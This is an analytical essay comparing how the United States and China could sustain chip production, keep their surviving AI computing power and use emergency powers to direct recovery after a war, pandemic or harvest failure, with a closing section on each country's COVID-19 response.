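Fabs typically keep a few weeks' to a few months' supply of most chemicals. After that, how long a fab can keep running depends on which machine parts wear out. In a DUV light source, the chamber that holds the gas wears out after billions of pulses, which can mean about a year of heavy use. EUV machines have more parts that wear out, including a mirror beside the light source that tin droplets gradually contaminate.

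One machine dismantled for parts can supply the others with motors, pumps and circuit boards, because these rarely fail. But it has only one or two of each part that wears out on schedule, and those are already partly worn.

A fab can last much longer by running fewer machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 20 lithography machines, each with a part that lasts 12 months in use. The installed parts are half worn on average, and the fab has ten spares. The installed parts have 120 machine-months left and the spares add another 120, so the fab could run all 20 machines for a year or five of them for four years. This works only for parts that wear out with use. It doesn't help with photoresist, which expires even if unused.

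The closest real-world tests are Chinese companies that lost American suppliers. In October 2018 the United States cut off Fujian Jinhua, a new memory company. American engineers left its fab within days, and the fab stopped work a few months later, before reaching volume production. But the company recovered, and *Innovation under Pressure* lists it among the memory makers increasing output in 2026.

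The memory company YMTC lost access to American equipment and servicing in 2022 but has kept producing and expanding since. According to the same essay, it now has an advanced production line that uses only Chinese equipment. YMTC is the best evidence that an established fab can survive losing a major supplier country. However, it could still buy from Japan and Europe while it adapted, and its storage chips gain capacity largely from stacking more layers, which requires deep etching more than very fine lithography.

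A fab can lose months of work even if it has every part it needs. When a cold spell in Texas cut power to Samsung's Austin fab in February 2021, the company lost work on about 71,000 wafers and needed more than a month to return to normal.

### Better fabs or fewer imports?

The case for China is that its fabs, though worse than American ones, are closer to supplying themselves. TSMC's Phoenix fab and Intel's newest process depend on EUV machines that Americans could not maintain indefinitely without foreign parts. If those machines failed, the United States would fall back to roughly China's present level, with better yields, by using an older Intel process that needs no EUV. That process, Intel 7, packs transistors about as densely as SMIC's 7 nm process and has run in high volume in Arizona. Engineers might need a year or more to adapt an AI chip to it, so they would have to start before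 the EUV machines stopped.

The claim about China is true of etching, deposition and packaging. It is not yet true of DUV lithography, though it could become true within several years. SMIC still depends on ASML machines for its advanced chips, and the Chinese replacements contain foreign parts. China's clearest advantage is its practice in keeping old ASML machines running with independent engineers and gray-market parts, which American fabs have never had to do. Chinese fabs are also preparing for a bill in the US Congress that would ban the servicing of machines at SMIC, Huawei and other companies.

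Memory is a bigger weakness for the United States than lithography. If trade had stopped in December 2026, the United States could have kept making excellent processors for a while, but not the memory that normally goes beside them. China could have made small numbers of lower-quality versions of both until its photoresist and machine parts ran out. The American memory gap should narrow from 2027 as Micron's new fab starts up, though Micron would still need to stack and package the memory in the United States.

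A complete end to trade is also an extreme assumption for chip-making, because the essential imports weigh little. A wafer might use about 0.2 liters of photoresist during production. A fab making 10,000 wafers a month would need about 24,000 liters a year, which a large cargo plane could carry in one trip. Spare parts for lithography machines can also travel by air. In the harvest case, food exports could stop while a few such flights continued.

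If only the United States and China fought, the Netherlands and Germany might survive undamaged and would probably keep supplying American fabs. Japan is a less certain supplier because China might attack the American bases there. Japan would also be unlikely to sell photoresist to China. If Russia joined the war and attacked Europe, the United States could also lose ASML and Zeiss. China's early start on its own lithography machines would help it most in that wider war, provided the factories and engineers survived.

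## Surviving AI computers against new chip production

A country that could not make AI chips would have to rely on the ones that survived. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it could lose a much larger share and still be ahead.

### How many chips each country has

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents because some chips are much faster than others. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million.

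Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The table applies these shares and this growth rate to the 2025 total, so its 2026 figures are rough.

| H100-equivalents | United States | China | Elsewhere |
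|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 14.5 million | 2 million | 3.6 million |
| End of 2026 | about 38 million | about 5 million | about 9 million |

The Chinese total is less certain than the American one because so many of the chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

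At the present growth rate, more than 60% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. Most chips that survived a catastrophe would therefore be nearly new.

### Where the chips are

The five largest American sites hold 4.9 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as all of China has. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,475,000, according to Epoch AI. Texas has 15 of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each.

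This concentration makes American AI vulnerable in a war. In September 2026, 86 sites, most of them American, held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Data centers are ordinary industrial buildings that would not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. If 124 Chinese warheads survived an American first strike, as in the earlier example, China could aim one at each of these sites. That would leave only 38 warheads for cities and military bases, and more than half of the world's AI computing power would be at other sites.

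China might also destroy some data centers without aiming at them. Epoch AI estimates that Google's sites in Omaha and Papillion, Nebraska, hold about 220,000 H100-equivalents. US Strategic Command's headquarters, which would be near the top of any target list, is in the same metropolitan area.

The known Chinese sites are much smaller. Alibaba has about 130,000 H100-equivalents at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has 81,000 at a site in Inner Mongolia and expects it to have 141,000 by early 2028. More computing is coming to the region under a national program to move it west, where electricity is cheaper. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned DeepSeek site of about one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

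Inner Mongolia is far from the coastal cities, but it contains one of China's new missile fields. Fallout from an American attack on the silos could keep staff away from the data centers for a while, though the chips should still work afterward. The United States could also attack the data centers with conventionally armed bombers and cruise missiles, while China has few conventional weapons that could reach Tennessee or Texas.

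### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese AI companies also rent computing power in other countries, which they would probably lose in a war. How much they rent is unknown. DayOne's site in Johor, Malaysia, was due to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, almost a tenth of the stock inside China, but Epoch AI does not list its users. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot, one of China's best AI companies, trained Kimi on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or in Thailand. If they were in Thailand, Moonshot would probably lose access to them in a war.

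The US government is already trying to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires exporters to get a license before supplying such chips to any data center in the world that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers already providing such services must obtain a license within 90 days. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. That is more than enough to run an existing model, but training a new one on that many chips could take a decade.

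American companies own many of the chips in third countries, so the United States would be more likely than China to keep access to them. A site planned for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates was due to have computing power equivalent to 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips by December 2026. In a war, either country would need working undersea cables or satellite links to use computers abroad.

### How many chips it takes to train a model

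Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, which engineers can do quickly on many chips or slowly on a few. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of progress in pretraining, the first stage of training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this figure includes the later stages of training.

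An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. This is a fifth of its theoretical peak for 8-bit arithmetic, and close to what Meta achieved when it trained its Llama 3 model in 2024. The calculation is then:

Chip-years = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 7,900

About 32,000 chips could do this in three months. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says a whole data center draws about twice as much as its chips, so the data center would draw about 45 megawatts. The table also covers Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in July 2026 as the largest known training run, and a project that uses ten times 10^26 operations because it includes experiments. The last two columns show how much of each country's estimated 2026 chip stock would be needed.

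| Operations | Chips for three months | Power | Share of US stock | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 220 MW | 0.4% | 3% |
| 10^27 (with experiments) | 320,000 | 440 MW | 0.8% | 6% |

Either country could therefore lose more than 90% of its chips and still train a model like those of 2026. The chips in a training run need fast connections, so the survival of at least one large site matters most. Horinger or Zhangbei would be enough for China. In the United States, Colossus 2 alone could do 10^26 operations in about two days.

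Electricity is unlikely to be the limit. Forty-five megawatts is less than 0.01% of either country's average output in 2025. If the grid were down, diesel generators could supply that much on about 1,800 barrels of fuel a day. Because Huawei's chips need more power, the equipment at Horinger draws two and a half times as much electricity as the equipment at Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. A 10^26 run there might take 80 to 100 megawatts, still very little for a national grid.

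A new frontier model would probably need more computing than the lowest threshold. McCandlish's statement covers "most" models, so the largest Claude models may have used more. Researchers also run many experiments before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for work other than the final training runs of released models. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Judging by Epoch AI's projections for Horinger, each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so he was asking for the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, roughly three times the 32,000 in the table. Even the 16,000 chips on offer could do 10^26 operations in about a year if they ran as efficiently as H100s.

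Running a model takes far less. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of about 40 H100s, and perhaps 50 would leave enough spare memory to run it. If only one in a thousand of China's chips survived, the country could still run about 100 copies. These would help engineers and officials but would be far too few to serve the general public.

### How quickly chips fail

There is no good public figure for how long AI chips last. Epoch AI says only that they generally last several years and that the exact figures are disputed.

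The best evidence on young chips comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory caused roughly half of the interruptions. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed per year. The rate of permanent failure was probably lower, because technicians can fix many faults by resetting or repairing the chip.

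Older chips may fail faster, and many can fail at once from the same cause. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had to replace thousands of the 18,688 GPUs in its Titan supercomputer after a few years because a small component was corroding. After a catastrophe, unsteady power and poor cooling would also shorten chips' lives. Operators could slow the losses by running chips below full speed and keeping some switched off as spares.

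China may have more practice at repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing banned Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month. But the United States has far more chips to take parts from. Pumps, power supplies or network equipment could run out before the chips do, since they also wear out and a data center needs them just as much.

### When new production would overtake the survivors

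Suppose country A has Δ more surviving chips than country B but makes no new ones. B makes P chips a year, and a share λ of all chips fails each year. After t years, A's advantage has shrunk to Δe^(−λt), while B has (P/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)) new chips still working. B overtakes A when these are equal:

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λΔ/P)

For example, if Δ is 2 million, P is 200,000 and λ is 0.1, B catches up after 6.9 years. By then it has made about 1.4 million chips, of which a million still work. Catching up takes 8.7 years if 3% of chips fail each year, and 5.5 years if 20% fail. Faster failure helps the country that makes chips, because the other country cannot replace its losses.

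If B's production starts s years late, the condition becomes:

e^(λt) = e^(λs) + λΔ/P

A three-year delay postpones the crossover by only 1.6 years, from 6.9 to 8.5 years, because A's chips keep failing while B rebuilds its fabs.

The next table applies the formulas to the estimated stocks at the end of 2026, with China as the only producer. It keeps the invented values of 200,000 H100-equivalents produced a year and a 10% failure rate. Huawei is expected to make 750,000 chips in 2026, equivalent to perhaps 370,000 H100s. Much of that output depends on foreign memory, so even 200,000 H100-equivalents a year might be too high for an isolated China.

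| Share surviving in the US | Share surviving in China | China overtakes | If production starts three years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | after 29 years | after 29 years |
| 50% | 50% | after 22 years | after 23 years |
| 10% | 10% | after 10 years | after 11 years |
| 1% | 1% | after 1.5 years | after 4 years |
| 10% | 50% | after 5 years | after 7 years |
| 5% | 50% | leads from the start | leads from the start |

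The longest times should not be taken literally, since few of today's chips would still work after 20 years. But they show that new production would hardly matter in the first decade after a pandemic or a harvest failure, which would leave nearly all the chips intact, and that power and staff would matter more. New production would become important only after a war that destroyed most of the data centers, and such a war would probably destroy fabs too.

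The table also assumes that the United States makes no chips. If both countries made them, P would be the difference between their outputs, and China would never catch up this way if the United States made more than China. The main reason to consider the case of no American production is the American shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

The country that overtakes its rival in chips also may not be the one that regains AI first. In the example with a 2 million chip advantage, B has a million new chips when it takes the lead, about 30 times the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months. Both countries could have been training models for years by then. The larger stock would let its owner run more experiments and serve more people.

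### What could cancel the American lead

Unequal damage is the most likely way for the United States to lose its lead in computing power. If half of China's chips survived, the United States would still be ahead with anything over 7% of its own. An attack on the large data centers alone might not reduce U.S. chips to that level, but one that also destroyed the smaller sites could. An electromagnetic pulse that damaged servers across the country might also do so.

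Losing the weights of the best American models would be a smaller setback. If the training code, the data and enough of the staff survived, a company could train a similar model again at one large site. In the meantime, it could use Kimi or another open-weight model. Losing the staff as well would be much worse, because much of what the staff know isn't in published papers.

Better training methods could also make up for a shortage of chips. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, matched it on several benchmarks because its developers selected and cleaned the training data more carefully. A country whose methods needed a seventh as many operations could match a rival with seven times its computing power. But China would have to keep such methods secret to benefit from them for long, and the United States would have more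 chips for the experiments that lead to new methods.

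## How each state would direct recovery

Stored grain and surviving AI chips help a recovery only if someone can decide who gets them and enforce that decision. China's national government has broader legal powers to do this than the US government, but the United States has more officials who could take over if its national government were gone.

### China's mobilization system

In China, the Communist Party decides whether to mobilize. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, about 170 legislators who normally meet every two months, makes the decision formally, and the president then issues the order. The April 2026 draft of the revised National Defense Mobilization Law puts a national mobilization commission under the party's central leadership and local commissions, down to the county level, under local party committees. The commissions coordinate, while ministries and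 local governments do most of the work. The draft had 80 articles and the adopted law has 82, so some details may have changed.

In peacetime, officials survey the people, equipment and production that the state could call on, known as "mobilization potential", and must keep the records current. The state stores strategic goods and encourages firms to hold extra stocks and spare capacity. Firms that would switch to military production must rehearse the change. Organizations in transport, telecommunications, energy, food supply and construction must keep trained emergency teams.

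Once the state has mobilized, county and higher governments can requisition civilian buildings, equipment and goods if the reserves run short. They must give the owner a receipt, return the property after use, and pay "fair and reasonable" compensation for losses. Homes and household necessities are exempt. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 have a duty to serve, including in disaster relief, though some groups, such as schoolteachers and the sick, are exempt. The age limits do not apply to people with special skills, so the state could call up a retired transformer engineer. The state can also take control of food, water, energy, finance and travel.

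### What the 2026 revision changed

The legislature adopted the revision on August 28, and it took effect on October 1. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from OSW, a Polish government-funded institute, finds that the revision greatly extends the state's ability to mobilize technology and data but is not a revolution. It also finds that the revision strengthens Xi Jinping's personal control while pushing state bodies out of the decision.

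If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act without waiting for the legislature, as long as they report to it at the same time. This widely noticed power was already in the 2010 law, but the revision widened the grounds for using it. In JETRO's translation, the 2010 law aims to protect sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security, and the new law adds "development interests". The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, thinks this could allow mobilization short of war.

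A pandemic or a failed harvest could threaten development interests without any foreign attack. However, the new law still defines mobilization as turning economic and social strength into "national defense capabilities", according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). China's separate Emergency Response Law covers ordinary disasters and also lets governments requisition property. Officials would probably use that law first for a pandemic or failed harvest.

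The revision also lets the government "expropriate" property as well as requisition it, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. Requisition is normally temporary in Chinese law, while expropriation transfers ownership. Expropriation would therefore be more useful to a government that expects to need a data center for ten years.

Several provisions of the April draft would cover AI companies, though it does not mention AI. The state could requisition a data center because it is a civilian facility. A model's weights are harder to fit under the requisition article, which lists physical things, but another article requires suppliers of energy, technology, data and software to put military research and production first. The adopted law also has a clause on developing mobilization capabilities in "emerging fields". The Institute for the Study of War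 thinks China could use the law to mobilize its civilian AI and drone industries.

### Why Chinese mobilization could fall short

Devin Thorne, an analyst who testified to a US congressional commission in 2024, describes thin staffing, unreliable data and reluctant firms as weaknesses. Richter and Wang describe the same three in a 2025 study. These weaknesses would do more harm after a catastrophe than in peacetime.

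The data problem exists partly because companies have a reason to underreport. If a trucking company reports all its trucks, officials know what they can take. The draft law sets fines for firms that refuse to report or give false figures, but inspectors must first find the missing trucks. The revision does add a new kind of survey. Shephard Media's *Global Ordnance and Sparkz disclose plans for 500,000 US-made UAV batteries* mentions that China would start surveying its defense supply chains on October 1. If officials do this well, they will learn which small factories make parts that nobody else makes, the information a government most needs when repairing a broken economy.

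The party makes up for some of the thin staffing. It has about 100 million members and branches in most neighborhoods, villages and large firms. Its members could distribute ration cards, count survivors and find electricians, though they are not trained mobilization staff.

### What an American president could order

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president issue priority orders, which a company must fill before its other orders, even if that means breaking a contract with another customer. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. After the hurricanes of 2017, FEMA issued 515 priority orders in about three months, for housing and for repairs to electrical systems (Levin 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to Congress).

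Funding for production under the Defense Production Act has grown quickly. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress must normally approve any project that would bring total spending on a single shortage above $50 million, but the president can waive this requirement in a national emergency.

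The president can't use the DPA to order people to work, because priority orders do not apply to employment contracts. The president can't use it to seize property either. The original act of 1950 included powers to requisition property and to control prices, wages and credit, but Congress let these expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

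Other laws fill some of the gaps. The military draft law lets the president take over a factory that refuses to fill military orders. In an emergency, the energy secretary can order power stations to run and utilities to connect to each other. Declaring a national emergency makes available more than 120 further powers in federal law.

State governors still have the requisition power that the president has lost. Emergency laws in California and Texas let the governor commandeer private property and pay for it later. Texas has many of the largest AI sites, so its governor could have a stronger legal claim to a data center than the president would. Governors also command the National Guard, about 430,000 part-time soldiers and airmen, until the president calls it into federal service. Under a governor's command, the Guard can police the streets, which federal troops normally may not do. But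 many Guard members are police officers, nurses or mechanics in civilian life, so calling them up can take them away from equally urgent work.

### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

The act was in force in early December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on December 11 unless Congress renewed it, as Congress has done at least 53 times. Its main powers lapsed in October and November 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress then revived them until January 30, 2026, and later until September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law moved the date to December 11 (text on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site). The president signed it on September 2, after it passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

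The large majorities suggest that few members of Congress want the act to end. It keeps coming close to expiry because its renewal depends on budget bills, and Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget on November 23 (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until September 2031. The bill would also require presidents to declare an emergency before issuing priority orders, which would be no obstacle after a catastrophe. A separate amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, could be a greater obstacle because it would limit certain controls on the civilian market to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days, while recovery could take ten years.

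Some sections of the act would stay in force after a lapse, including the one on voluntary agreements, which lets competing companies cooperate with protection from antitrust law. AI companies could use it to share their surviving chips. Congress approved the act retroactively after it lapsed in 1990 and 1991. After an attack, a president would probably issue priority orders even if the act had expired, and most companies would probably obey. Lack of practice is a greater risk than a lapse. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8071* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would require the committee that oversees the act to run simulations.

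### If the top leaders die

The American order of succession has 18 people. The vice president comes first, followed by the speaker of the House, the senior senator of the majority party, and the cabinet secretaries. Nearly all of them work in Washington, so one warhead could kill most of them. That is why one cabinet member stays away when the rest gather for major speeches. The rules could also lead to a dispute. If a cabinet secretary became acting president and the House then elected a new speaker, the speaker could claim the job.

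Congress would be harder to restore than the presidency. In most states the governor can appoint a replacement senator, but only an election can replace a member of the House. A 2005 law calls for special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats are empty, which would be very hard to hold without electricity or mail. Until then, a few surviving members might have to renew the Defense Production Act and approve all spending, and a court might question their authority to do so.

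In China, the vice president would succeed the president, but that office has little power of its own. Xi rules as head of the party and of the Central Military Commission, and he has no designated successor in either role. The party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, chooses the general secretary. Many members run provinces, so some would survive an attack on Beijing, but they would have to find each other and agree on a new leader. The Central Military Commission is in worse condition. By January 2026, five of the seven people appointed to it in 2022 had been investigated or expelled. This is a serious weakness because the law gives the commission half of the authority for emergency mobilization.

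A leader's death alone need not paralyze China. When Mao Zedong died in September 1976, rival leaders fought over the succession and one faction arrested four senior figures within a month, while factories and farms kept operating. But Beijing was intact and the rest of the leadership was alive, which might not be true after a strike on the capital. The concentration of decisions around Xi makes the system more fragile in that case.

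### Could provinces and states govern alone?

Both countries' local governments are large enough to run a recovery. Guangdong has more people than any European country except Russia. Chinese local governments do about 85% of all public spending, and provincial leaders are responsible for their provinces' grain reserves. The economist Chenggang Xu calls China a "regionally decentralized authoritarian" system, in which Beijing controls appointments and provinces do most of the governing. A province cut off from Beijing would therefore have staff, police, warehouses and a party organization.

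A Chinese provincial government cut off from Beijing would not have clear permission to act. Beijing appoints provincial leaders and moves them between posts, partly to keep them from building a local following. A party secretary who seized a power line or printed money without instructions might have to answer for it if the central government recovered. Some secretaries would act anyway, but cautious ones might wait for weeks.

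An American state has its own electorate, legislature, courts and line of succession, so its governor could start repairs without permission from Washington. Lack of money would constrain governors sooner than lack of legal authority, because states can't print currency and get about a third of their revenue from the federal government. Some states might issue their own scrip, as many cities did in the 1930s.

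In both countries, the main danger is that regions with food or fuel would keep it for themselves. Iowa grows far more corn than it can eat, but New York depends on food from other states, and Guangdong on grain from the north. In 1936 the Los Angeles police sent officers to California's borders to turn back poor migrants. Without a federal government to stop them, governors could likewise turn back grain trains at their borders. Hoarding would also hold back AI, because a region might have a data center but no supply of electrical transformers or spare parts.

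### Which kind of government handles disasters better?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers tell the government where people are going hungry and voters punish leaders who ignore it. India had famines under British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed about three million people, but none on that scale after independence. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million. Critics point to food crises in democratic Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though these killed far fewer people. Sen also acknowledged that democracy did much less to prevent ordinary malnutrition, and that India's death rate in normal years had been far higher than China's.

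The Chinese famine is the clearest example of information failure. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports and kept exporting food while villagers starved. Meng, Qian and Yared calculated in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that China produced enough food in 1959 to avoid mass starvation. Death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person, because the state had set its quotas in advance and could not adjust them when harvests fell short.

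False reporting continued after the famine. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compares official growth figures with the brightness of countries' lights at night and finds that the most autocratic governments overstate annual growth by about 35%. Beijing can now check harvests by satellite, which makes a repeat of 1959 less likely, but checking whether a county has the 40 working transformers it reports would be much harder.

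Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) tested the wider claim with data on 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths, and democracies had fewer deaths than other countries. This is modest support for the American system, because democracies differ from autocracies in many ways that are hard to measure, and every disaster in the data left most of the country intact and able to help.

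Sen's argument also applies best when there is enough food but the government fails to share it. After a severe loss of sunlight there might not be enough, and reporting would not change that. His two mechanisms would weaken too, because newspapers need power and transport, and officials might postpone elections.

The main arguments for concentrated authority are that it can act quickly and move resources between regions. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake killed nearly 90,000 people, China's central government assigned 19 provinces and cities to rebuild one damaged area each and told them to spend at least 1% of their annual revenue on it for up to three years. Most of the rebuilding was finished in about two years. An American president could not order a state to do the same. The same authority let Chinese officials silence parents who asked why so many schools had collapsed, so the builders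 responsible for badly built schools faced less scrutiny.

### Would American democracy survive?

In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that only authoritarian governments could impose the sacrifices that severe scarcity would require. If he was right, the comparison between a democratic United States and an authoritarian China would apply only to the first months.

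Some evidence supports him. Lührmann and Rooney found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu found in *Storm Autocracies* (2022) that severe storms made the governments of island countries more authoritarian, perhaps because people accepted tighter control in exchange for relief. Storms arrive at random, which makes it more likely that they caused the change.

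However, established democracies have survived very large wars. The United States held a presidential election in 1864, during its civil war. Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War, rationed food for 14 years, and voted its wartime leader out of office in 1945. These cases are encouraging, but they fall well short of a nuclear war because neither country lost its government or most of its cities.

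An authoritarian turn would not necessarily help the United States rebuild faster. It could bring the information problems of one-party rule without a party like China's, which has 100 million members to carry out orders. State governments could also resist, which would protect some local democracy but might split the country.

### Giving power to AI while people are hungry

Suppose a government has restored a small part of the grid and some of its citizens are short of food. Training a model with 10^26 operations in three months would take 45 megawatts, which could instead supply 450,000 homes with an average of 100 watts each, enough for a small refrigerator and a few lights. Running one copy of an existing large model on 50 chips would take about 70 kilowatts, enough for 700 homes at the same rate. Few officials would refuse to supply 70 kilowatts if the model might help engineers repair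 the grid, but committing 45 megawatts to training would be a serious political decision.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The defense, energy or homeland security secretary certifies that the work is necessary for national defense | Party leaders decide, and the legislature or an emergency order makes it official |
| Chips | The commerce secretary gives government work priority or allocates data center capacity | Local governments requisition the data center, or its owner puts military work first |
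| Electricity | The energy secretary gives orders to utilities | A state grid company follows instructions |
| Staff | The company has to persuade them to stay | Officials can assign them to defense service |
| Likely resistance | Governors, courts, Congress, the press | Local officials, and protests if hunger is severe |

The American side of the table follows the division of powers Levin describes, in which the agriculture secretary allocates food, the energy secretary allocates energy, and the commerce secretary allocates most other things. Only the president can weigh them all against each other. A September 2026 order complicated this slightly by letting the Interior Department also use some of the energy powers (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026)). If a governor wanted the 45 megawatts for water pumps and food storage, a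 utility could receive two conflicting orders, and the dispute might go to court. Newspapers would report that the government was powering computers while children went hungry. The project might stop, or officials might have to show that it would help feed people.

Chinese leaders could decide in one meeting to power a training run and start supplying the electricity the same day. But officials told to deliver both grain and electricity might falsely report success on both, so the leaders could keep the run going for months without knowing how severe hunger had become. If the hunger lasted, the project could lose its power crews and coal miners.

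China would therefore probably start training sooner if Beijing survived, as it would in the pandemic and harvest cases. After a war that destroyed both capitals, an American governor with a data center and a working power station could start first, because they would not need to wait for permission.

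## What the COVID-19 responses showed

COVID-19 is the only recent disaster that struck both the United States and China and forced both governments to direct people, factories and supplies in an emergency. It destroyed no factories and killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, and most of those who died were old. The two responses are therefore better evidence of how each government makes decisions than of what would happen if a disease killed large numbers of workers.

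### China from Wuhan to near-elimination

Local officials in China wasted the first weeks of the outbreak. On January 3, 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about a new pneumonia and who later died of it. Officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until January 20. Li (2025), in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*, describes the incentive behind such delays: senior leaders reward favorable figures, so local officials hesitate to report bad ones. On January 11, a Shanghai scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, let a colleague publish the virus's genetic sequence without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day.

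China responded quickly once Beijing took charge. On January 23 the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, and soon afterward most of the surrounding province. Builders finished a 1,000-bed hospital in about ten days. Officials turned 16 sports halls and exhibition centers into wards with around 13,000 beds, so that people with mild cases would not infect their families. Other provinces sent more than 42,000 medical workers, whom they could spare only because the virus had barely reached those provinces.

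Chinese factories made about 10 million masks a day at the start of February 2020, when many were closed for the Lunar New Year holiday, and 116 million a day by the end of the month. Carmakers and electronics companies set up their own mask lines within weeks. But fewer than 2 million of the masks made each day by then were N95 respirators, which reliably protect nurses from airborne viruses and were much harder to make quickly than simple masks.

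China then nearly eliminated the virus through lockdowns, mass testing and strict border quarantine, a policy known as zero-COVID. In three monitored districts of Wuhan, deaths from January to March 2020 were 56% above expected, while the rest of China had no overall increase. Li cites an estimate of 17,900 excess deaths nationwide in 2020 and 2021, against 4,820 officially reported COVID-19 deaths. The estimate comes from a model because China has not published full death records. It is still believable, since a virus spreading widely among people without immunity would have filled hospitals across the country, as it did in December 2022. Even if the true number were ten times the estimate, China's death rate would have been less than a twentieth of the American rate.

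### Shanghai and the unprepared exit

Zero-COVID became much harder to sustain when the more contagious Omicron variant arrived. Shanghai confined its 25 million residents to their homes for most of April and May 2022. China had plenty of food, but many residents ran short because the lockdown had also stopped the drivers and couriers who delivered it. In the second quarter, the city's economic output was 13.7% lower than a year earlier, and national growth slowed to 0.4%.

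China's government had already seen Omicron kill about 9,000 people in Hong Kong in early 2022, most of them elderly and not fully vaccinated. Mainland China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but it had started with working-age adults. In late November 2022, only about 66% of people over 80 had completed the basic course, and about 40% had received a booster.

China's vaccines were weaker than the best foreign ones, but this was not the main problem. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an effectiveness of 55% against death among people over 80 for two doses of CoronaVac, a leading Chinese vaccine. In Hong Kong, a third dose raised protection against severe illness and death to more than 90% among older people. China therefore had an adequate vaccine and nine months' warning, but it spent much of that time and a great deal of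 money testing healthy people every few days.

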